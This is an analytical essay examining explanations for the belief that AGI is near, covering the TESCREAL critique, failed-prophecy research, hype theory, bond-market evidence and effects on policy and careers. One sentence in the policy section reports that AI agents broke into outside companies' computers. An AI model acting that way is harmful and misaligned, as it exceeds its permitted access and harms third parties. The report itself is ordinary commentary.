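Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, focus more on why anyone wants to build AGI than on why people think it is near. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, explains on its *TESCREAL* page that their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four share the hope that technology will take people far beyond their biological limits. The other three aim, respectively, to reason better, to do as much good as possible, and to protect the people of the far future.

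In their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes from that movement remain widespread among people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead, because safety procedures can be developed for those.

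The historical link between transhumanism and eugenics is real in at least one case. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But the word's history is little evidence of what a machine-learning engineer thinks today. Showing that discriminatory attitudes are unusually common among people building AGI would require comparing them with other engineers.

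People in the bundle also disagree about what to do. Ben Goertzel wants to build AGI and opposes regulating it, while Yudkowsky wants an international ban. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. The label does describe a real network of people who have read the same books, some of whom have funded one another, but it doesn't reliably predict any one member's opinions. Globaia, in notes to a summary of the paper, adds that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. If so, the bundle might help explain why a few founders made AGI their goal, but it can't be the main reason that thousands of their employees now expect it soon.

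### What believers do when a prophecy fails

People who compare belief in AGI to a religion often expect believers to become more fervent when their predictions fail. This idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who thought aliens were sending her messages. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers flying saucers would rescue them.

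Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the psychologists, her followers, who had avoided publicity until then, began to seek it eagerly. Festinger attributed this to what he called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. On his account, people who had given up jobs and friends for the prophecy could reduce their discomfort by persuading others that it was true.

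*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues that most of this is false and that the psychologists knew it. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, drew on Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which opened to researchers in early 2025, according to Bunk. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before December. One leading member, a doctor, lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

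The psychologists had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the events at the climax of the book, and one of the paid observers pretended to receive psychic messages. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* points out that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group. With so many impostors present, it would be hard to know what Martin's followers would have done on their own, even if the book had reported everything accurately.

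Later studies mostly failed to find the same effect. One study of a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse didn't happen found no lasting conviction or new drive for converts. Another found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, and two found that Jehovah's Witnesses won fewer converts after failed dates. Kelly thinks scholars came to believe in the effect because of survivorship bias, since movements that collapse after a failed prophecy leave little trace to study. An influential review from 1985 listed five groups as survivors, but Kelly found that two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify what had become of another.

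The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruitment is too narrow. Martin and her closest followers gave up the flood prophecy, but their belief in aliens deepened, and she spent years channelling messages as "Sister Thedra". Kelly replies that only belief in the specific prophecy would support the psychologists' theory. Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws do much to weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance, which other evidence also supports.

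Someone who predicted AGI by 2025 and now says 2030 has also given up a date while keeping the general belief. Whether that is reasonable depends on what else supports the belief. Martin had only her messages, while the forecaster can point to systems that have improved a great deal since the first prediction. That improvement is probably a better explanation of why so many people still expect AGI than any psychological mechanism for coping with failure. "AI 2027" doesn't fit Festinger's theory either, since its researchers lengthened their timelines when progress fell behind their scenario.

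Survivorship bias does apply to belief in AGI, though. A journalist in San Francisco in 2026 meets the people who still believe. Those who lost interest after a disappointing model have moved to other work, so the community looks more resistant to disappointment than it would if they were counted.

### Heaven's comparison with conspiracy theories

In October 2025 MIT Technology Review published Heaven's article as part of a series on conspiracy thinking. He lists three ingredients of a conspiracy theory: a scheme flexible enough to survive when things don't go as planned, a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. He thinks AGI "just about checks all those boxes".

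As an example of flexibility, he cites the reaction to GPT-5, when believers who had expected more from the model pushed back their predicted dates for AGI but didn't conclude that it was unattainable. He also quotes Goertzel, who doubts that language models will become AGI but adds that "you can't prove it's not true". For hidden truths, he cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which he reads as dividing people into those who see what is coming and those who don't. Salvation is easy to find in executives' promises that AGI will cure diseases and let people colonise the galaxy.

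Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles at McMaster University, offered Heaven a comparison from his research in Arizona on People Unlimited, a community whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two founders, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong, so no death could count against the belief.

Belief in AGI is much easier to disprove than the beliefs of People Unlimited. Someone who predicts that AI will be able to do a list of tasks by the end of 2027 can be proved wrong. Moving a predicted date back after GPT-5 launched was reasonable, but treating the launch as proof that AGI is impossible would have been an overreaction. The comparison with People Unlimited fits best when believers blame every failure on the wrong model or prompt, or refuse to define AGI.

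The supposed hidden truth about AGI is also easier to examine than it was. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is inevitable and near. Inevitability is hard to support, but the companies have since published proofs and opened some of their research to outside examination, so anyone can now dispute much of what impresses the companies. Conspiracy theorists also usually claim that powerful people are concealing the truth, whereas AI executives have talked openly about AGI.

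Heaven accepts some of these objections. He writes that AGI isn't exactly a conspiracy, that the analogy isn't perfect, and that he doesn't want to dismiss the "often jaw-dropping" results that believers have achieved. He also admits that believers don't accuse a secret elite of holding AGI back. He then suggests, half-seriously, that the people promoting AGI for profit are the puppet masters. This changes the argument, because if executives encourage a belief for profit, that is ordinary salesmanship, and the customers who believe them aren't conspiracy theorists.

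When Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger called this "completely backwards". He said the article of faith is that AGI *won't* happen, and that sceptics are denying the obvious. He thinks AGI may be about five years away. He conceded that no one knows for sure, but said there was no obvious reason it wouldn't come.

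Krueger's reply works against someone who is certain that machines can never match people, because that certainty needs an argument and few sceptics have a good one. It doesn't answer someone who doubts only the date. The absence of an obvious obstacle is a reason to think AGI is possible, but a five-year forecast also needs evidence about the speed of progress, and asking for that evidence doesn't require faith.

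### How promises help to make themselves true

The sociologist Kelly Joyce told Heaven that she sees the predictions as more banal, part of the technology industry's long pattern of overpromising. Sociologists have studied this pattern for decades, in work on the "sociology of expectations" by Harro van Lente and others. In their view, a promise about a technology changes what people do. Investors supply money, students choose the subject, and rival companies join in so as not to miss out, all of which makes the promise more likely to come true. Moore's law is the usual example. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and chip companies later organised their research around keeping up that pace.

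But a promise can't make just anything come true. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of working within ten years if no one funds it and a 40% chance if every possible investor does, and let *s* be the share of investors who are persuaded:

chance of success = 0.05 + 0.35 × *s*

Belief can make a founder's inflated forecast accurate, but only up to a limit set by the technology. If she claims a 40% chance of success, she is wrong at first but becomes right if everyone believes her. A claim of 90% would still be too high, however many people believed it.

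In the 1980s the Reagan administration found such a limit. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent $1 billion on general advances in AI, partly from fear that Japan would make them first. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, calls the programme a universally acknowledged failure, even by its own standards. Spending on language models has so far achieved much more, since the models have kept improving as companies spent more.

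In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes the "deep hype" around AGI from ordinary hype, which is short-lived because people can judge a promised product once it arrives. Deep hype promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined time, so the promise is nearly impossible to check in the present, and attention and investment can continue for years.

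In this account, nine kinds of uncertainty keep it going. Four are about AGI itself, namely what the word means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive, and how anyone will make money from it. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill the gaps with what the paper calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things that people take seriously because scientists and engineers describe them. Vagueness helps because a technology that might do anything can appeal to every investor, and its promoters can change the promise after a disappointment much more easily than a company that promises a new kind of insulin.

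This is a good description of how a vague promise survives. It explains, for example, how Altman can say both that AGI will bring enormous abundance and that the world will mostly go on as before. But the paper is theoretical, and its quotations from AGI's promoters illustrate the theory without testing it. Researchers could test it by asking investors why they invested, or by comparing vague promises with precise ones to see which attracted more money. The paper discloses that ChatGPT helped to find some of its sources.

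Some of the examples are also wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Shane Legg's 2011 forecast among claims that AGI is just around the corner, but Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, then 17 years away. The paper also dates an open letter calling for a pause in AI development to six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate, but the letter appeared in March 2023 and he testified in May. More importantly, the paper describes AGI as not technically feasible, which is one of the main points on which believers and sceptics disagree.

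Hype explains the spread of the belief better than its origin. Yudkowsky co-founded his research institute in 2000, and people were still rolling their eyes at Legg in 2010, when there was little money in AGI. Both men helped persuade investors, so investment can't have been the original reason for their own belief.

### Critics who spread hype

AI Now Institute makes the stronger claim that talk of AGI helps the industry. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can set its unlimited future benefits against any present harm or expense. The institute also argues that promoters can excuse the faults of today's models by saying AGI will be a new kind of system without those faults. And as long as investors expect AGI to arrive, they have a reason to keep paying for computing power, which benefits the few companies that already have the most.

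The institute criticizes people who warn of extinction and compares their warnings to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. It argues that the warnings encourage people to adopt flawed systems by describing those systems as all-powerful. This is plausible, but the institute doesn't measure how many people adopted AI because of such warnings or how many were put off by them.

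The historian Lee Vinsel had made a similar complaint about critics of technology in general. In a 2021 essay, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept a company's claims about what its product can do, but present those abilities as harmful instead of beneficial. A professor who warns that chatbots are about to abolish teaching, without checking whether they can teach, helps the company promote them. People who study AI's present harms can do this as easily as people who fear extinction.

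Vinsel advises finding out what the technology does before praising or condemning it. An evaluator who finds that a model can help attack a power grid, and publishes the tests, isn't spreading criti-hype, even if the developer's share price rises.

### What an explanation can establish

In an essay quoted on Slashdot, James O'Sullivan argues that who gains when people expect AGI matters more than whether it will arrive. The question of who gains is worth asking, but the answer can't show whether AGI will arrive.

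The genetic fallacy is treating a belief as false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing, in a vision of a snake seizing its own tail. The theory was right despite its strange origin. Similarly, an engineer could believe in AGI because he is afraid of dying, and AGI could still arrive in 2029.

Geraci avoids the fallacy by saying that the religious claims in popular books on AI influence funding and public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". Gebru and Torres's objection doesn't depend on AGI being impossible either, since they would object to the project even if it were about to succeed. Heaven comes closer to the fallacy when he says the comparison with conspiracy theories can reveal AGI as a "fever dream", but his conclusion depends far more on a separate argument,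 that intelligence isn't a quantity that can keep going up.

Explanations of this kind can still show that someone's testimony deserves less weight. Suppose Priya gives AGI by 2032 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She learns that a group of engineers expect it by that date. She assumes they are three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, so her odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Later a sociologist convinces her that the engineers would have said the same thing either way, because they grew up longing for AGI. Their opinion is then not evidence about when AGI will arrive, and she should go back to 20%.

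She shouldn't go down to 5%, because learning that a witness is unreliable is a reason to disregard the testimony, not evidence that the opposite is true. To go below 20%, she would need a reason to doubt AGI itself, unless her original 20% also came from listening to people like these engineers. The AI Now Institute gives such a reason, citing the AAAI's 2025 survey, in which 84% of respondents said that neural networks alone are "insufficient to achieve AGI".

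The sociologist's explanation also doesn't change the other evidence. If an engineer who longs for AGI writes a program that runs, it also runs for people who don't share that longing. Explanations of belief therefore matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as hints about unreleased models, and least for published results.

### Explaining the sceptics

The same methods work on people who doubt AGI. Alan Turing tried this in 1950, in the paper that proposed the Turing test. He discussed the theological objection that God gives immortal souls only to human beings, so no machine can think. He also discussed what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe they are impossible. He suspected this feeling was quite strong in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more highly than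 others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

A critic of the sceptics could add that a professor who has spent thirty years on a rival method has reasons to hope that language models fail, and that a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect and readers who expect to hear that the bubble is about to burst. Some sceptics raise the standard for AGI when a system meets it, which shows the same flexibility that Heaven attributes to conspiracy theories. The idea that a few rich men manufactured a worldwide belief for their own benefit also resembles a conspiracy theory more than METR's graphs do, although these men do have an obvious motive.

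AI companies have far more money at stake than their critics and far more means of spreading their views, so it makes sense to discount their claims about AGI more heavily than those of sceptics. Discounting either side's claims doesn't help much in working out when AGI will arrive. If motives make both sides unreliable, an outsider has to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either.

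### Asking the believers

Most of these explanations are based on what prominent people have written and said, but a few researchers have spent time among less prominent people. In the 1990s the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied scientists who worked on "artificial life", computer programs that imitate living things, and noticed religious themes in their work. Geraci later interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life for his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, according to its publisher.

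Geraci's own findings complicate his theory. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older staff had read Moravec's book *Mind Children*, while students had mostly met such ideas in science fiction. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of the kind he calls Apocalyptic AI. So the ideas were familiar, but people did not need them to build robots. He thought faith in the Singularity was more common among AI researchers than among roboticists.

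All this predates ChatGPT. Cohen now studies transhumanism and AGI, and sees many parallels with the magical thinking he studied before. Krueger told Heaven that some AI developers see the technology as humanity's natural successor and feel about it somewhat as parents feel about their children, though he added that these developers usually have no children. This is his impression of people he knows. Jasmine Sun's essays and Karen Hao's interviews contain much more detail, but they are journalism, and neither writer tried to question a representative sample.

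In *Taking the AGI pill*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes Altman's description of "really grappling" with the idea of AGI, a process that most OpenAI staff have been through and that Altman found both exciting and terrifying. Altman expects much of the world to go through it over the next few years. Carrigan thinks sociologists urgently need to study this process as something that happens to people, "rather than a front in the culture politics of technology". He had found plenty of journalism about it but still had to look for research based on interviews or observation.

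Such a study could test the three explanations against each other if it followed people over several years. Researchers could interview engineers about their timelines, religious background and feelings about death before they join an AI company, then interview them again every six months. If the religious explanation is right, those who most want to escape death should come to believe soonest, whatever they see at work. If Heaven is right, the engineers' confidence should hardly change when a model disappoints them. If the belief is mostly hype, it should weaken in people who leave for jobs where nobody profits from it. If the engineers are mainly responding to evidence, their timelines should shorten after surprising results and lengthen after disappointing ones, about as much as those of well-informed people outside the industry. The researchers would have to keep interviewing those who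 lose interest and leave, or they would repeat the mistake that Kelly found in the research on failed prophecies.

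## What the belief does to policy, money, research and private lives

The belief that AGI is near can affect people who don't share it, because believers may write laws, lend money or choose what scientists work on. Critics and believers both make strong claims about these effects. Experiments and market data provide evidence about a few of these claims, but many others are only plausible.

### Does talk of AGI crowd out present harms?

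Many critics say that the belief draws attention away from the harms AI does now. They argue that time ministers spend on human extinction is time they can't spend on biased hiring software or deepfake pornography. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that people had recently discussed existential risk from AI in the White House, in Downing Street and at the European Parliament, so political leaders were giving it some of their time. The AI Now Institute cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who used the prospect of AGI to dismiss AI's harm to the climate. He argued that people aren't set up to solve climate change together and that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

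According to the reply to *Nature*, the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to give the risk of extinction some attention, but it doesn't show that doing so has no drawbacks.

One version of the charge is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that this can be true only if the talk caused the hype. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led people to invest in AI, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

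Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines about AI catastrophes, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

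Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, they should also have lowered the ratings of those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines, first test | Effect in the third experiment |
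|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the +0.18 differs clearly from zero, and it goes against the charge. The −0.42 fits the charge and narrowly missed statistical significance, but the third, larger experiment didn't reproduce it. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

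This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about deepfakes, but much weaker evidence about legislators, editors or the people who award grants. Participants can rate two dangers equally high, but a committee with time for only ten hearings has to divide them between subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Researchers could study this by counting hearings, bills and grants on each subject over several years. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that one group of legislators, the UK House of Lords, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they mustn't distract policymakers, although its committee didn't rule out catastrophe.

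Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger that people read about, but not how soon AGI would arrive. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the date in an experiment with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told three groups that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the groups given earlier dates weren't significantly more alarmed than those given later ones. According to ScienceBlog, support for measures such as retraining barely changed, and the 2060 date caused more worry about losing jobs within ten years than the 2026 date did. Menon and Zhang suspect that many people didn't believe the early date.

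People may find early dates more believable now. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, though the institute campaigns on the subject (*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*). But people who expect AI soon may still not act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health problems move the public more than extinction does. If they are right, campaigners who worry about AGI should talk more about present harms.

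### Racing and slowing down

The AI Now Institute thinks warnings of all-powerful AI have encouraged an arms race with China and increasingly aggressive US export controls. The first broad controls on advanced AI chips can be explained without those warnings. The US government announced them in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and justified them by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses.

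Short timelines later became an explicit argument for export controls on chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the controls. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought the controls could determine whether China had enough chips to build it too. Ben Buchanan, who told Ezra Klein that AGI was coming, was a White House adviser while the Biden administration tightened the controls. At least one believer was therefore close to the policy, though officials with longer timelines might have made the same choice.

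The case for chip export controls depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Suppose the controls keep Chinese companies two years behind for the next eight years, but also push China to build a chip industry that eventually overtakes America's. The United States will have its lead when it most wants one if AGI arrives in year three, but the controls may have helped China if it arrives in year fifteen. A person's timeline can therefore decide whether they support the policy, even if they agree with their opponents about everything else.

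By 2026 people were also using short timelines to argue for slower AI development. A call for "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it.

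Amodei's two essays don't contradict each other, since a country that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise sees no good case against either enforcing export controls much more strongly or preparing to slow development if that proves necessary. A short timeline alone doesn't justify racing or slowing down. People who expect AGI soon have a reason to race if they also think the first country to build it will dominate the others, and a reason to slow down if they also think nobody knows how to control it. Many think both, so they argue about whether China would slow down too.

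President Trump didn't welcome the idea of slowing down. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. About two weeks later, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and external auditors. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. By the end of September, the belief that AGI is near had clearly influenced the government's terminology, but it had not produced a legal limit on the pace of development. The belief's influence is also hard to separate from that of events. AI agents had broken into outside companies' computers that summer, which would also worry people who think AGI is far off.

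### The evidence from interest rates

If investors expected AGI to make everyone much richer soon, or to kill everyone, long-term interest rates should show it. The relevant rate is the *real* interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be rich soon save less and borrow more, which pushes this rate up, and people who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. The usual formula is:

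*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (which includes the chance of dying before spending the money), *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer to consume similar amounts each year. Economists call *σ* the curvature of the utility function. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%.

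Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a blog post in January 2023, then developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). America's 30-year real rate had averaged only 0.7% in 2022, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years. If the investors were wrong, believers could make a great deal of money by betting that rates would rise.

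Real interest rates did rise, though probably not because of AGI. In March 2026, Basil Halperin told the economist David Beckworth that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, its highest in 20 to 25 years (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center, 2026). He attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation. He thinks the rate would be far higher if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe about AGI.

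A low rate shows that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they could still think it has a reasonable chance. Suppose they expect growth over the next 30 years to average either 2% or 10%, and *ρ* and *σ* are as before. Averaging the value of a bond across the two futures gives these rates:

| Chance investors give to 10% growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
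| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

At even odds of explosive growth, the interest rate is 5%, well below the 7% midpoint between the rates for slow and explosive growth. A bond's fixed payment is worth more to people if growth stays slow, because they are poorer, so that possibility has more influence on the bond's price. If investors raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from zero to 10%, the rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, which other causes could easily hide. Similarly, a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years would raise a 3% rate to only about 5.3%.

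Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examines how interest rates change when AI news arrives. The first version of the paper, which covered models released in 2023 and 2024, found that yields (rates of return) on long-term government bonds fell, although on the reasoning above an impressive new model should raise them. A Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2025) summarised the paper's answer as "No".

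In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a version that covers 30 releases from four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, they compared the release dates with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters' median date for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier or later around the same time. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases for which it had moved earlier.

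Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the price of bonds not directly connected with AI. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is much harder to say what the investors expect. In the simplest model, each AI release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

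Whether expecting AGI raises or lowers interest rates depends on who gets the money. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, suggests one way rates could fall. If AI enriches people who own shares and hurts those who depend on wages, the people who buy safe bonds may expect to be poorer even while the economy booms. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that growth could rise from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate fell almost to zero. But in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found that expecting transformative AI could push rates up substantially, because households would compete for the wealth that would give them control of AI labour.

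Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would rise even if only a minority became rich. They also argue that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. This defence works best for the most extreme forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings wonderful new products as well as more of the old ones, people may want to save for the new ones.

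Another explanation for the fall in yields is that rich people save more of their income, so an AI boom that makes them richer could increase the supply of savings. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron also doubt that falling yields mean investors expect less growth, because faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring that debt, which counts against this explanation. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept private but rose around the release of those that anyone could download.

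So bond prices are decent evidence that most investors don't confidently expect explosive growth for everyone. But AGI could arrive without that kind of growth, and investors can be wrong, so bond prices are poor evidence about AGI itself.

### AGI as a goal for research

Some AI researchers object to AGI as a goal for their field, whether or not it is near. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

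- *Illusion of consensus*: people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing.
- *Supercharging bad science*: a vague goal makes it harder to design a good test or notice a failed one.
- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers treat a choice about what society should want as purely technical.
- *Goal lottery*: money and luck decide which goals the field adopts, whatever their merits.
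- *Generality debt*: developers put off decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will do everything.
- *Normalized exclusion*: people outside a narrow group have little say in the goals.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends setting more specific goals, pursuing several approaches at once, and involving more disciplines and communities. If the goal is, for example, an AI system that detects a certain cancer as reliably as two radiologists, researchers can test whether they have met it, and patients and doctors can say whether they want such a system.

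The first two traps fit much of what has happened with AGI, since Jensen Huang could announce its arrival without saying what he meant. Using DeepMind's scale of AGI levels reduces the illusion of consensus. One objection is that aiming for generality has produced results. The models that prove theorems also write software and play unfamiliar games, and a field that had pursued a hundred narrow goals might have taken much longer to build them. But companies could have built general-purpose models because customers wanted them, without making AGI the aim.

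It isn't clear how far the goal of AGI dominates research outside the companies that pursue it. In the 2025 AAAI survey, 77% of respondents said they would rather design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. The traps may therefore do the most damage in a few rich companies, where academics have the least influence.

### Study, savings and careers

Some people have changed their plans because they expect AGI soon. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had taken leave from MIT because she worried that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. In the same month, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* that he doesn't put money into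 a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people still exist.

Soares is thinking of catastrophe, while Hendrycks also allows for abundance. Either outcome would give a person less reason to save. Chow and colleagues cite evidence that people act on such expectations when they trust them. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. But a genetic test is far more reliable than any forecast of AGI, so people have more reason to plan around it.

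These cases can't show how many people have made such choices. Reporters have little reason to cover a student who expects AGI by 2030 but stays at university, or one who quietly returns after a year away. Everyone named here also works on AI safety or left university to do so. They had friends who took the danger seriously and organisations willing to employ them, and an attractive job may have mattered as much as the belief that AGI was near. Halperin says people in San Francisco are staking their own careers and tens of billions of dollars on rapid change, but he doesn't give names or numbers. Records of university leave and pension contributions would be better evidence than interviews.

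People who expect AGI soon can limit what they lose if they are wrong. Suppose a woman stops paying £5,000 a year into her pension from 2027 to 2031. She has £25,000 more to spend, but if life carries on as normal and her investments would have grown by 4% a year after inflation, she will have about £72,000 less in 2056. She risks much less if she pauses for one year and then reconsiders. Similarly, a student risks much less by taking a year's leave than by giving up the degree, because students can usually return from leave.

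### Hostility on both sides

Sceptics and believers both complain about how the other side treats them. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) reports that online attacks on Olivia Guest, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Iris van Rooij, all prominent critics of AI, increased around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He describes many of the attacks as misogynistic and directs readers to the women's social media accounts for examples. He compares the attackers to an inquisition that treats a request for evidence as a lack of faith. He also writes that companies "surely" orchestrated some of the attacks, but he gives no evidence, and such abuse could be common without any company arranging it.

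Believers more often complain of ridicule. *Big bang, low bar* cites a *Washington Post* article whose sources said that claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research". When Emma Hoes announced her results, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, accepted and welcomed her findings but called the phrase "beyond obnoxious".

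Ridicule can also change what believers are willing to say. Mowshowitz writes in *The Three AI Pills* that he has mostly stopped discussing possibilities such as self-replicating nanotechnology, although he thinks they are rather likely. When he mentions them, people attack them and use them to dismiss his whole argument "and you as a person". He now argues only from abilities he is confident advanced AI will have. This probably makes his case stronger, but his readers get a milder version of what he believes. He may then think a critic who answers only that version has missed the point.

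Misogynistic abuse is worse than being laughed at, but these accounts don't show how common either is. They come from people involved in the argument, who notice insults to their own side more than insults to the other. A researcher could measure this more fairly by collecting replies to well-known believers and sceptics over the same few months and asking people to judge how abusive each reply is without knowing which side it was aimed at.
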